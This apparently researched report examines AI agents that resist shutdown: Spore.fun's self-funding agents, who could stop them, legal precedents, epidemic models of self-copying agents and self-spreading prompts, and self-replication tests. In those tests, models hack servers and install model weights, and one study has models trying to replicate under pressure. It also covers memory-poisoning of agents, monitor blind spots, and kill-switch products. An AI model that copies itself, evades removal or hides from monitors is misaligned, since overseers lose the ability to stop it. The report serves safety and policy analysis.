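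Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as an experiment in which AI agents had to pay for their own computing. Each agent issued a token on the Solana blockchain, promoted it on X, and used the proceeds to cover its computing bills. An agent whose token reached a market value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent whose token did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down.

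In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) counted 13 descendants of the original agent over four generations. On 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

The published accounts disagree about whether anyone could have stopped these agents. *Sovereign Agents* states that even the developers could not terminate them. But in *Trustless Autonomy*, a developer told the interviewers, "We added a kill-switch to SPORE.FUN", and explained that the server stops running an agent whose market value has been falling for two weeks. *Spore in the Wild*, which draws on interviews with two of the core developers, reports that they could terminate any agent at will.

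The earlier accounts are more convincing because they come from people who built the system, and the later paper does not mention anyone removing the switch. The developers also intervened during the experiment. Automated traders called snipers were buying up each new token as soon as it appeared, which wiped out the first offspring, so the developers changed the launch procedure for the second generation and again for the third. They could therefore halt the population and also correct it, at least from one generation to the next.

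### Who could still stop one

**Validators** could refuse to process an agent's payments. Hu and Rong argue that validators cannot single out a contract this way without breaking the protocol's rules. That is true of a single validator, and the others would work around its refusal, but a large enough group can agree to change the rules. Either way, the agent's program would keep running as long as its host did not require payment.

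Chip makers designed trusted execution environments so that even the makers could not access what is inside. But the proof of which program is running relies on the maker's certificates, and the maker could stop certifying a particular chip. Services that require the proof would then reject an agent running on that chip. The secrecy is also imperfect. Allen and colleagues point out that users have to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the keys, and that the hardware may have flaws. Someone who extracted an agent's private key could take its money and impersonate it.

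**Hosts** have the most direct power, since they can switch off a machine even if a trusted execution environment hides the program running on it. But because hosts cannot see what they are running, it is hard to know which machine to switch off, and a host can only stop everything on its computer rather than a single agent. If the agent has stored a backup elsewhere, another host may be able to restart it. Hosts can also be in many countries and can relocate, as Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021.

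**Whoever manages the keys** may be better placed to stop or correct an agent. One developer interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* described a system in which a single key, a group of key holders or an on-chain vote decides whether an agent may run and which updates it receives. If a group holds the keys, stopping the agent requires a quorum. An agent's sole control of its credentials can also have a time limit. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he that had sole control of its X account and wallet during its run, but with a timed release that let people recover the credentials.

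**Model providers** can cut off an agent that relies on a closed model, as Anthropic could have done with OpenClaw. They can't do this with an open model, and some open models have no single company behind them. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) cites a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants who did not need to trust one another. The agent still needs somebody's processors to run the model, so the power to cut it off passes from the model company to the hosts.

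**Exchanges and currency issuers** control much of the money. Many automated payments use stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar. Circle and Tether can freeze the stablecoins they issue, and do so when sanctions require it. An agent could instead hold Bitcoin or ether, which no issuer can freeze, but their value changes from day to day. An agent that depends on its own token for income also needs exchanges where people can trade it.

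**Social platforms** mattered most for Spore.fun. Its agents needed attention on X to sell the tokens that paid for their computing. X limits an account to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number for automated access. Since April 2025 it has also banned accounts it considers inauthentic. Suspending the agents' accounts would have cut off their income, though an agent with $114,000 in savings might have kept running for a long time.

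Several parties could each have hindered an agent like those on Spore.fun by acting alone, but only the developers with the kill switch, or the host if someone could identify that host, could have halted the agent within minutes.

### The case for agents that nobody controls

*Trustless Autonomy* is based on interviews with eight people who had experience with such agents and on eight recorded talks from a 2025 Ethereum conference. The main reason they gave for building these agents was distrust of people. A human fund manager can run off with the money or quietly change the rules, but when the agent has the only key, no person can do either. Anyone can also inspect the payments on the blockchain, and the agent has no corporate host that could be pressured into censoring it.

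The weakest part of the case is one interviewee's claim that "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do," because language models do sometimes deceive people. A trusted execution environment proves which program is running, but not that the program's decisions are honest or sensible.

A broader argument is that concentrated control over AI is itself dangerous. An AI system is far easier to control than an employee. Its developers choose its training data, can test it in millions of situations and can alter its internal workings, and it has no legal right to refuse. In the past, running a police state or a large fraud required the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. With AI, a government or company can buy loyal labour, including enough to read everybody's messages. The cost of developing the strongest models also favours organisations that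 are already rich. On this view, a switch that can halt or correct every agent is dangerous because whoever holds it can also use the agents for their own purposes.

This is a serious argument, but it supports having many controllers rather than none. If a thousand people each own an agent and can switch it off, no company controls them all, and every agent still has somebody who can stop it. Defenders can reply that a government could order all thousand owners to comply. An agent that publishes banned news is meant to survive such an order, but the same protection would keep a fraudulent agent running. *Sovereign Agents* asks how a design could yield to legitimate intervention while resisting illegitimate intervention, and leaves the question open.

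### The case that nobody can intervene

The critics worry mainly that nobody at any layer has to take responsibility for an agent, because each party has a reasonable excuse for not acting. A cable operator does not know what its cables carry, and a validator processes every valid payment. A host cannot see the program on its machine, and the chip maker cannot access it either. Nobody can fine or imprison the agent itself.

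In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong divide this problem into an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a person responsible for the agent, and an incapacitation gap, where the authorities know who is responsible but that person cannot change or stop the agent. The two gaps need different remedies. For example, a law requiring every agent to belong to a registered company would give courts someone to sue, but suing the company would not by itself halt an agent it could no longer reach.

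Being unable to access a running agent is a problem even if its creator meant well. On Spore.fun, trolls found that the agents stored every message they received, and they repeated an insult until an agent began using it. An interviewee described a similar attack that gave an agent a false memory of owning somebody else's token. Nobody could have removed that memory if the agent had been fully sealed.

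Hu and Rong wrote or co-wrote much of the research on these agents, including the studies that provide most of the evidence about Spore.fun. Their descriptions are detailed, but their strongest claims that the agents can't be stopped describe an ideal design more than the systems they studied. Three events better show what happens when somebody tries to intervene.

### Reversing the DAO theft

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in its code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into a separate contract. The fund's rules prevented anyone from withdrawing the money for several weeks.

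Ethereum's developers first proposed that miners, who then did the job of today's validators, block transactions involving the stolen money. They dropped this plan after researchers found it would expose the network to attack. The developers then released a version of the software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. A minority kept using the old record, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

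Ethereum's community overrode its blockchain in 2016 to reverse a theft from the DAO, an investment fund. Ethereum was then a year old, and the DAO had attracted about a seventh of all ether. It is unclear how far this precedent extends. In 2018, the community declined to make a similar change to release about half a million ether frozen by a software accident. Confiscating an AI agent's funds might also lack the broad support that rescuing investors from a theft had.

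Even a successful fork would take only the agent's money on that blockchain, and the agent could move its funds to another blockchain while people debated the fork. The 2016 rescue was possible because the contract had a built-in delay. A similar delay on an agent's large payments would give people time to react without giving anyone permanent control over the agent.

### Restarting Solana

Solana, the blockchain that Spore.fun used, has stopped completely several times because of overloads and software faults. The outage in September 2021 lasted about 17 hours, and the one in February 2024 lasted about five. Each time, the validators had to agree in online chats on the last valid entry, install corrected software if necessary, and restart together. The network resumes once validators with 80% of the stake, the currency they have put up as a deposit, are back online.

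These restarts show that a large group of independent operators can coordinate within hours. But the operators all wanted the network running again, since none of them earns anything while it is down. To deliberately halt a working network, validators with more than a third of the stake would have to stop taking part, at their own expense.

Stopping Solana would also be a poor way to stop an agent, because it would freeze everyone's payments on the network and leave the agent's program running on its rented machine. The agent could resume spending when the network restarted.

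### The legal fight over Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pool deposits and let users withdraw their money to a different account, which hides where it came from. Its developers gave up the ability to change the main contracts in 2020. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, were using it to launder money.

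In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the contracts kept processing payments. That November, an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because contracts that nobody can change or control are not property that it can block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. In August 2025, a jury in New York convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other, more serious charges.

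Tornado Cash is Hu and Rong's main example of an incapacitation gap, and it is a good one because the code kept running even after the authorities identified the developers and won convictions. But the paper also cites research that found a sharp drop in the service's use under the sanctions, because companies that connect people to the blockchain complied with them.

An AI agent would probably be easier to stop. The Tornado Cash contracts cost their developers nothing to keep running, because each user pays a fee for each transaction. An agent has to keep renting a computer and paying for a model. If the companies around it refuse its money, it eventually stops, which a smart contract never does. (It may not stay stopped, because anyone can send money to its wallet and a backup might let it resume.)

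The prosecutions also affect who is willing to keep an off switch. Allen and colleagues say the legal argument against the developers rested on their running the service rather than on their having written the code. One interviewee in *Trustless Autonomy* had reached the same conclusion about an agent whose token somebody else had launched: "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible". Liability gives developers a reason to behave well while they keep control, but it could also tempt them to give up that control.

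### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires that smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements can be safely terminated or interrupted. The seller of the application, or a business that deploys such contracts for others, is responsible for this. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the other requirements as robust access controls, an archive of the transactions and code, and consistency with the agreement that the contract carries out.

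The rule avoids the problem that courts faced with Tornado Cash because it applies to developers while they can still change the code. They have to include the stop function before releasing the contract.

Article 36 covers only contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, so it does not apply to a contract that issues an agent's token or manages its savings. Interrupting a contract also would not stop an AI program that runs on a separate machine. Applying the article also requires an identifiable seller or deployer, but a developer could deploy a contract anonymously.

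The requirement may soon disappear. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* (2025). The AI part of the package moved faster than the data part. In June 2026, iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reported that Parliament was still working out its position on the data part and that talks with the member states had not begun. In July, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the member states' draft as still open to negotiation. Article 36 is therefore probably still in force in December 2026, but businesses have little reason to redesign their contracts around it.

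### How many there are and how independent

There seems to be no reliable recent count of self-sovereign agents. *Trustless Autonomy* reports that thousands of decentralized agents had been deployed, but its source is a 2024 market listing. The combined market value it gives, $10 billion in December 2024, measures what speculators paid for the agents' tokens, not what the agents could do.

Most of these agents were much less independent than the label suggests. One interviewee pointed out that the models and the logic connecting them run off the blockchain and that the agents interact on centralized platforms. Another expected that most agents would "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which sorts existing projects by how autonomous they are and how they use blockchains, places agents that pay for themselves from their own revenue in one of the categories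 with the fewest projects.

Hu and Rong traced a family of 14 agents in Spore.fun, the best-documented attempt, and 13 of them had died within five months. But those agents ran on the models of early 2025 and could earn money only by selling tokens to speculators. Current agents can do software work that people would pay for. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes self-supporting agents as a near-term possibility. The main obstacle may now be finding customers and hosts willing to deal with them, rather than the technology.

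## Self-copying agents and emergency measures against them

An agent that covers its own costs is hard to stop if nobody knows where it runs. If it also copies itself, removing copies has no lasting effect when new ones appear faster than old ones are removed.

### Copying against removal

Let $b$ be the rate at which each copy makes new copies and $r$ the rate at which defenders remove existing ones, both per day. The number of copies $N$ then changes according to

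$$\frac{dN}{dt} = (b - r)N$$

and falls only if $r$ is greater than $b$.

If copies double every two days when nobody interferes, then $b = \ln 2 / 2$, or about 0.35 per day. The average copy lasts $1/r$ days, so the population shrinks only if defenders remove the average copy in less than $1/b$, or about 2.9 days. This holds even if some copies last an hour and others a month, because the population shrinks if the average copy makes less than one further copy before its removal.

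Removing all the copies takes a very long time if removal is only slightly faster than copying. The table starts with one copy and assumes that nobody removes any copies until the delay ends.

| Delay before removal starts | Copies by then | Days to get back to one copy, if copies last 1 day on average | The same, if copies last 2.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 32 | 5 | 65 |
| 20 days | 1,024 | 11 | 130 |
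| 30 days | 32,768 | 16 | 195 |

The delay in finding each new copy also matters. If defenders need three days to find a copy, the population keeps growing even if they delete every copy as soon as they find it.

A shortage of suitable computers eventually slows the growth. If there are $K$ of them and copies look for new ones at random, the copying rate falls to $b(1 - N/K)$, and the population settles at

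$$N^* = K\left(1 - \frac{r}{b}\right)$$

If agents can take over cleaned computers again, a population with 100,000 computers available and copies that last five days on average levels off at about 42,000 copies. If owners secure half of the computers in advance, each search succeeds half as often, so doubling takes four days instead of two. Defenders then have about 5.8 days on average to remove each copy, so the five-day removal that failed before is enough to shrink the population.

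### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

Text can also spread through an existing population without any agent copying its weights. A self-spreading prompt is text that causes an agent that reads it to pass it on, for instance in a message or a shared file.

Epidemic models describe this well. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), studied one in which each infected node infects its neighbours at some rate, recovers at another rate, and can then catch the infection again. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of infection along one link divided by the rate of recovery, and let $\Theta$ be the chance that a link leads to an infected node. When the infection is rare, a node with $k$ links is infected with probability of about $\lambda k \Theta$. Averaging this over the nodes that links lead to, which tend to be well connected, gives

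$$\Theta = \lambda \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle} \Theta$$

The infection can therefore sustain itself only if $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\langle k \rangle}{\langle k^2 \rangle}$$

This threshold is 1 divided by $\kappa$, the ratio that determines how many random failures a network can withstand. In the random graph with a mean degree of 4, $\kappa$ is 5, so clean-up has to be at least five times as fast as infection along a single link. In the earlier power-law example, $\kappa$ is 18.8 and clean-up has to be almost 19 times as fast, because the hubs that keep the network connected through random failures also keep an infection going.

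If every node has a similar number of links, the formula reduces to 1 divided by the mean degree. For a mean degree of 6 it predicts a threshold of 0.167, and simulations in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, by the same two researchers, gave 0.164. An infinite power-law network with an exponent of 3 or less has no threshold, so even a very weak infection persists, though at a low level. At a mean degree of 6 and $\lambda = 0.05$, the researchers' formula for the infected share gives about 0.25%.

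Real computer viruses behaved similarly. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani examined records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, depending on the type, although anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report. So a remedy can exist for months without reaching every machine that needs it.

Recent experiments with language-model agents suggest that text can spread well above the threshold. *AgentWorm* (2026) put measured infection rates into a model in which each agent contacts five others per cycle and 5% of infected agents are cleaned up per cycle. The ratio of spread to clean-up was between 21 and 32, and any ratio above 1 sustains an outbreak. At those values, about 95 to 97% of agents would be infected at any time, and bringing the ratio below 1 would require cleaning up roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of infected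 agents every cycle. The model gives all agents the same number of contacts, and a network with hubs would require even more clean-up.

*Mind Viruses* (2026), which tested ideas that agents pass on in conversation, gives a simpler rule for when such ideas spread exponentially. If each conversation passes the idea on with probability $p$, each agent must talk to more than $1/p$ others, which is more than 20 others when $p$ is 5%.

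Actual outbreaks are less regular. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), where agents infected one another through shared files, 20 of the 23 infections in one run traced back to a single agent. The number of further infections per agent fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out, and total infections grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially. Early removal of the agents whose files are most widely read would presumably help a lot, but defenders would have to identify them within a few steps.

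Populations infected in this way are usually easier to correct than those whose agents carry their own weights, because the operator of the message channel can delete the text and the model's supplier can train the model to ignore it.

### What tests of self-replication have found

To copy itself fully, an agent needs a computer, a copy of its weights, a working installation and a way to keep it running. For *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) wrote 86 tasks covering these stages. They concluded that the five models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat, though the models succeeded at many parts of the process. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models did consistently well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and to keep their access.

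In another 2025 experiment, by contrast, a 32-billion-parameter model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target computer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed both studies and found that neither showed an agent overcoming a realistic series of obstacles to replicate without help.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested the stages together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. The table shows the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

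| Model | Full control of the target | Weights copied | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open weights | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open weights | 58% | 56% | 33% |

All three Claude models could break into the server, and nearly all the progress was in moving the model and starting it. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead.

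In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B received one instruction on a machine in Canada and copied itself in sequence to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers stopped the experiment. Stronger models have come out since, so current success rates are probably higher.

But the targets were easy, because each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agents knew its address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable processors. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much weaker results against a company with even moderate monitoring.

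*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) used a more varied network of 33 machines, all with common real-world weaknesses. Over seven days, the program copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines and reached up to seven generations. Counting the machine it started from, the number of infected machines doubled about every 1.6 days, close to the two-day example above. Growth in such a small network is a poor guide to growth on the internet, which has far more targets, most of them harder to find and enter.

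Only some of those copies ran a model. Copies on weaker machines sent their questions to copies on machines with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models. Guan and colleagues correctly stress that the population had no single point of control, but the copies on weaker machines all depended on the GPU machines. Defenders who found and shut down every GPU machine would leave the remaining copies without a model.

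### Small models on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested much cheaper hardware at Anthropic. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the model's speed as 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

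In a separate test on eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2, a larger open model, spread to all eight in four of five trials. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, and expect a population of this kind to take days to double.

The test made spreading easier than it would normally be. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had orders to spread, and that the targets required no password. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the missing password and call the results an upper bound. The forecast therefore estimates when small models will pass this test,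 and a population would need to do more than that to spread through real homes.

Slow copying helps defenders only if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. If the number of copies doubled every four days, owners would have to clean the average infected device within 5.8 days to stop the growth, and few people check a television box for malicious software that often. I worry more about agents on such devices than about large models on servers, where somebody pays for the processor and has a reason to check what it is doing.

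### Whether agents would try, and whose weights they would copy

All these agents copied themselves because somebody told them to. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when their task put them under pressure and they had access to a computer cluster. A person could also release such a program deliberately, in which case the model's tendency to copy itself unprompted would matter much less.

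Refusals offer limited protection. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 first attempts, but anyone with the weights can retrain an open model to stop refusing. Although models' measured ability to replicate has risen, Air and colleagues report that Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger one of its safety levels, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not affect releases.

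Protecting the weights of closed models still blocks one way they could replicate. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested whether a model could reproduce by training a new model instead of copying a file. Small models could, and they evolved under selection, but this remains technically and economically infeasible for a large model. A large closed model would therefore have to steal its own weights, or send out copies of a different model, as Claude did in the Palisade test.

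### Paying for computers and staying hidden

In 2024, METR set out rogue replication as a threat model, describing agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Whether a population of these agents could last depends on its income and on how easily people could find it. The 2026 copying experiments tested neither over an extended period.

Air and colleagues put the price of renting a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A copy that earns less than this eventually loses its computer, which reduces the population just as removing the copy would. A month of doubling produces 32,768 copies, which together would need $0.8 million to $1.6 million a day. Capable agents might earn that through ordinary work or crime, but both involve customers or victims, payment accounts and complaints. Nearly all the Spore.fun agents stopped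 running, although they attempted far less.

Guan and colleagues think stolen computers give attackers a lasting advantage, because each additional machine is free and can help capture the next. But a copy of an agent needs a steady supply of new machines to capture if it has to move whenever an owner notices it.

Researchers also disagree about how visible the copying would be. Experts interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues agree that the signs are observable in principle, but reply that large transfers are routine at companies that run AI models. They add that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect a break-in.

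That comparison shows why detection has to improve, but a population couldn't keep doubling every hour for 10 days. That would take 240 doublings, and it would run out of computers within the first two days. Its growth depends on how long a copy takes to find its next computer, which nobody has measured on the open internet. If copies face a constant chance of removal and half of them are gone within 10 days, the population grows whenever copying alone would double it in less than 10 days.

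I think a population of large models could be numerous, fast-growing or hard to detect, but would struggle to be all three for long. This depends on current prices and model sizes, which are both changing in ways that make it easier for the agents.

### Options when no owner can stop the population

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three emergency measures against an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of the three reliable.

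**An electromagnetic pulse** from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can damage electronics and power grids over a large area. It would hit hospitals and water pumps as well as data centres, and some of the computers running copies might survive.

**A global internet shutdown** would stop most copying between distant machines, but agents with local weights would keep running. Suppose a shutdown stopped all copying when there were 32,768 copies, and each copy then lasted an average of 10 days before people removed it. Getting down to one copy would take more than three months. Removal might also be slower than before the shutdown, because defenders use the internet too. A complete shutdown would be especially hard to achieve, and a partial one would probably let the agents keep spreading.

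**Specialised AI tools** could find and delete the copies, or spread widely and compete with them for the same computers. Of the three measures, only this one speeds up removal without first cutting off everybody's services. But Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that an AI built to hunt rogue agents would probably need to be about as unconstrained as those agents. People would then need to be able to stop these tools as well.

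Governments may also lose time working out what they are dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only about a week into the game, which is long enough for a population that doubles every two days to grow about elevenfold. Attributing the attack emerged as one of their main needs.

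### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much they disrupt infrastructure, and each class has two versions. If an AI system deliberately works against people, authorities escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. If control fails by accident, for instance because many agents react to one another too fast for human oversight, automatic circuit-breakers separate the systems and allow a quick restart.

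| Class | Against a deliberate adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre disrupted | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international coordination | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing |
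| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting cross-border links |

Circuit-breakers could be installed now with fairly little political opposition, because stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear plants already use them. Gruetzemacher wants them to disconnect by default if they fail or are tampered with. He mostly rules them out for Class 2, where a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

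These emergency measures are poorly suited to a population of simple self-copying agents. Gruetzemacher describes such a swarm as spread over cloud servers and consumer devices, with members that are individually unsophisticated but collectively hard to eradicate. Class 1 measures work only if the agents depend on infrastructure that authorities can reach, and shutting down data centres would miss agents on consumer devices such as television boxes. Class 2 measures would reach those agents by cutting off the electricity, but a swarm of modest agents may never justify that much disruption.

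Containment also has to be followed by removal. If a shutdown leaves 32 copies out of 32,768, and the computers they captured are still vulnerable when service returns, ten doublings restore the original population in 20 days. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted safe mode until checks are complete. Even then, nobody could be certain that the last dormant copy was gone. Replacing the affected equipment would make removal nearly certain but would cost far more.

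### Surviving the countermeasures

Because a shutdown also harms everyone else who depends on the infrastructure, Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measures would cause. Class 2 measures would interrupt food, water and medical supplies, possibly for billions of people. If a country could not survive a long power cut, its leaders could sensibly order one only against something even worse, which would give the agents longer to spread.

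Preparations such as food reserves, backup supplies of medicine and spare power equipment reduce the harm of a shutdown, so leaders can justify it earlier and are more likely to go through with it. But if the harm done by the agents grows in proportion to their number and they double every two days, halving the damage from a shutdown justifies it only two days sooner. Detecting the agents ten days earlier gains as much time as cutting that damage by 97%. The stronger reasons to prepare are that it would save lives during a shutdown and that it also helps with storms, wars and ordinary cyberattacks.

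Gruetzemacher adds that credible countermeasures could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. Deterrence might work on a system that plans far ahead and expects to lose, but it would do little against a swarm of small models that copy themselves because someone told them to.

He also recommends measures that keep a shutdown physically possible, such as manual controls at power stations that no cyberattack can bypass. For robots, he proposes hardware that stops working without regular authorization from people. Both would have to be in place before an incident, and in many countries, since copies would spread across borders. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global loss of infrastructure, but according to Gruetzemacher no state has acted on their findings.

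## Kill switches on sale and in law

Most AI agents have an owner who wants to be able to stop them. In autumn 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company CrowdStrike released tools to do this, and a bill in the US Congress would require the largest AI companies to keep a working shutdown capability. These measures might stop an agent before it causes an emergency that calls for cutting off networks or power.

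### NVIDIA's sandboxes and hardware monitor

NVIDIA (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. Its open-source software, OpenShell, runs agents in sandboxes, and its hardware, Sentry, monitors the agents from a separate chip.

According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, an agent starts with no access, and its owner grants what the task needs. These limits also apply to code the agent writes and to other programs it starts. Shutting down the agent's sandbox should therefore stop any sub-agents inside it, but not those the agent has started elsewhere.

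A supervisor program outside the agent checks each outgoing request and can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. A rule that let agents download packages but not upload anything might have prevented the message board at OpenAI in July, but no such rule was in place.

The supervisor also holds the real passwords and keys, and adds them to a request only after approving it. Because the agent doesn't have them, its owner can withdraw its access without waiting for keys to expire.

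A gateway manages many sandboxes together, so an owner can halt a group of agents or correct it by changing its permissions. Before changing permissions for a whole population, the owner can use OpenShell to check the proposed set against the owner's limits and get an example of any action that would exceed them.

NVIDIA's Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a processor separate from the one running the agent. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its software boundary (Lacsina, 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*). The separate hardware resembles the Army laboratory's stop receivers for drones. But an agent that does harm using only the permissions its owner gave it never crosses the boundary, so it would not trigger the quarantine.

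Sentry also requires a machine with a BlueField-4 chip. NVIDIA builds the chip into every computing and storage system of Vera Rubin, its data-centre platform, but a laptop running an OpenClaw agent doesn't have one. OpenShell can be used more widely because it runs on local machines as well as in the cloud, with open or closed models.

The owner still has to choose OpenShell before launching the agent. NVIDIA says the security boundary must exist at launch, and that the harness is a poor place for it because developers design harnesses to be modified. OpenShell therefore can't help catch an agent that somebody else has already started without it.

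Trend Micro objects that OpenShell controls what an agent can do on its host but does not inspect what agents tell one another. One compromised agent could still mislead all the agents further down a chain. NVIDIA's supervisor can now filter some of this traffic by request type, but such a filter would not detect false content in a permitted message.

### CrowdStrike's switch

In early September, SiliconANGLE reported that CrowdStrike did not yet have a kill switch of the kind customers might expect. The company launched one on 3 November as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for securing agents. According to the press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), the switch stops an agent where it runs, prevents it from launching again and cuts off its access to the company network.

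At launch, the switch could do less than that. CrowdStrike (2026) describes it as quick control over access to models and a foundation for wider containment. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the machines themselves soon, without giving a date. Controls for cloud environments, identities, online applications and browsers were also in development.

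The working part relies on an AI gateway, a relay between a company's agents and the models they call. When an administrator triggers the switch, the gateway blocks the agent's requests. The agent can then no longer decide what to do next, but its harness and any ordinary programs it started earlier may still be running. The switch would not affect an agent that uses a local model or can reach a hosted one without the gateway.

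CrowdStrike also lets a company choose which agents may run on the machines it manages. This could block an employee's unapproved agent on an office laptop, but not on the employee's own computer.

With CrowdStrike's kill switch, a person has to decide both to cut off an agent and to restore its access, according to *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026). This should keep a stopped agent from resuming by itself, as agents waiting for Amazon's cloud service would have done after the 2025 outage. It also means that how quickly an agent is stopped depends on how quickly the person on duty responds.

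Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a similar tool that stops agents by blocking the credentials they need for their work. An operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or everything in a company's account (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*).

There seem to be no published independent tests of how well these products stop an agent. The analysts quoted by Slashdot expect the effectiveness of CrowdStrike's switch to become clear only after extensive use in live systems. More is known about how well monitoring detects a problem. Scribner reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials each. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. A switch that works in milliseconds is no use against an attack that nobody has noticed, though ordinary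 misbehaviour may be easier to spot.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, compared the documentation of 30 prominent agents. It found no documented stop option for several products that act autonomously, including Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's automations. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop all agents or withdraw the whole deployment. Products without a documented stop option may still have one, but an owner would have to find it during an emergency.

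### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

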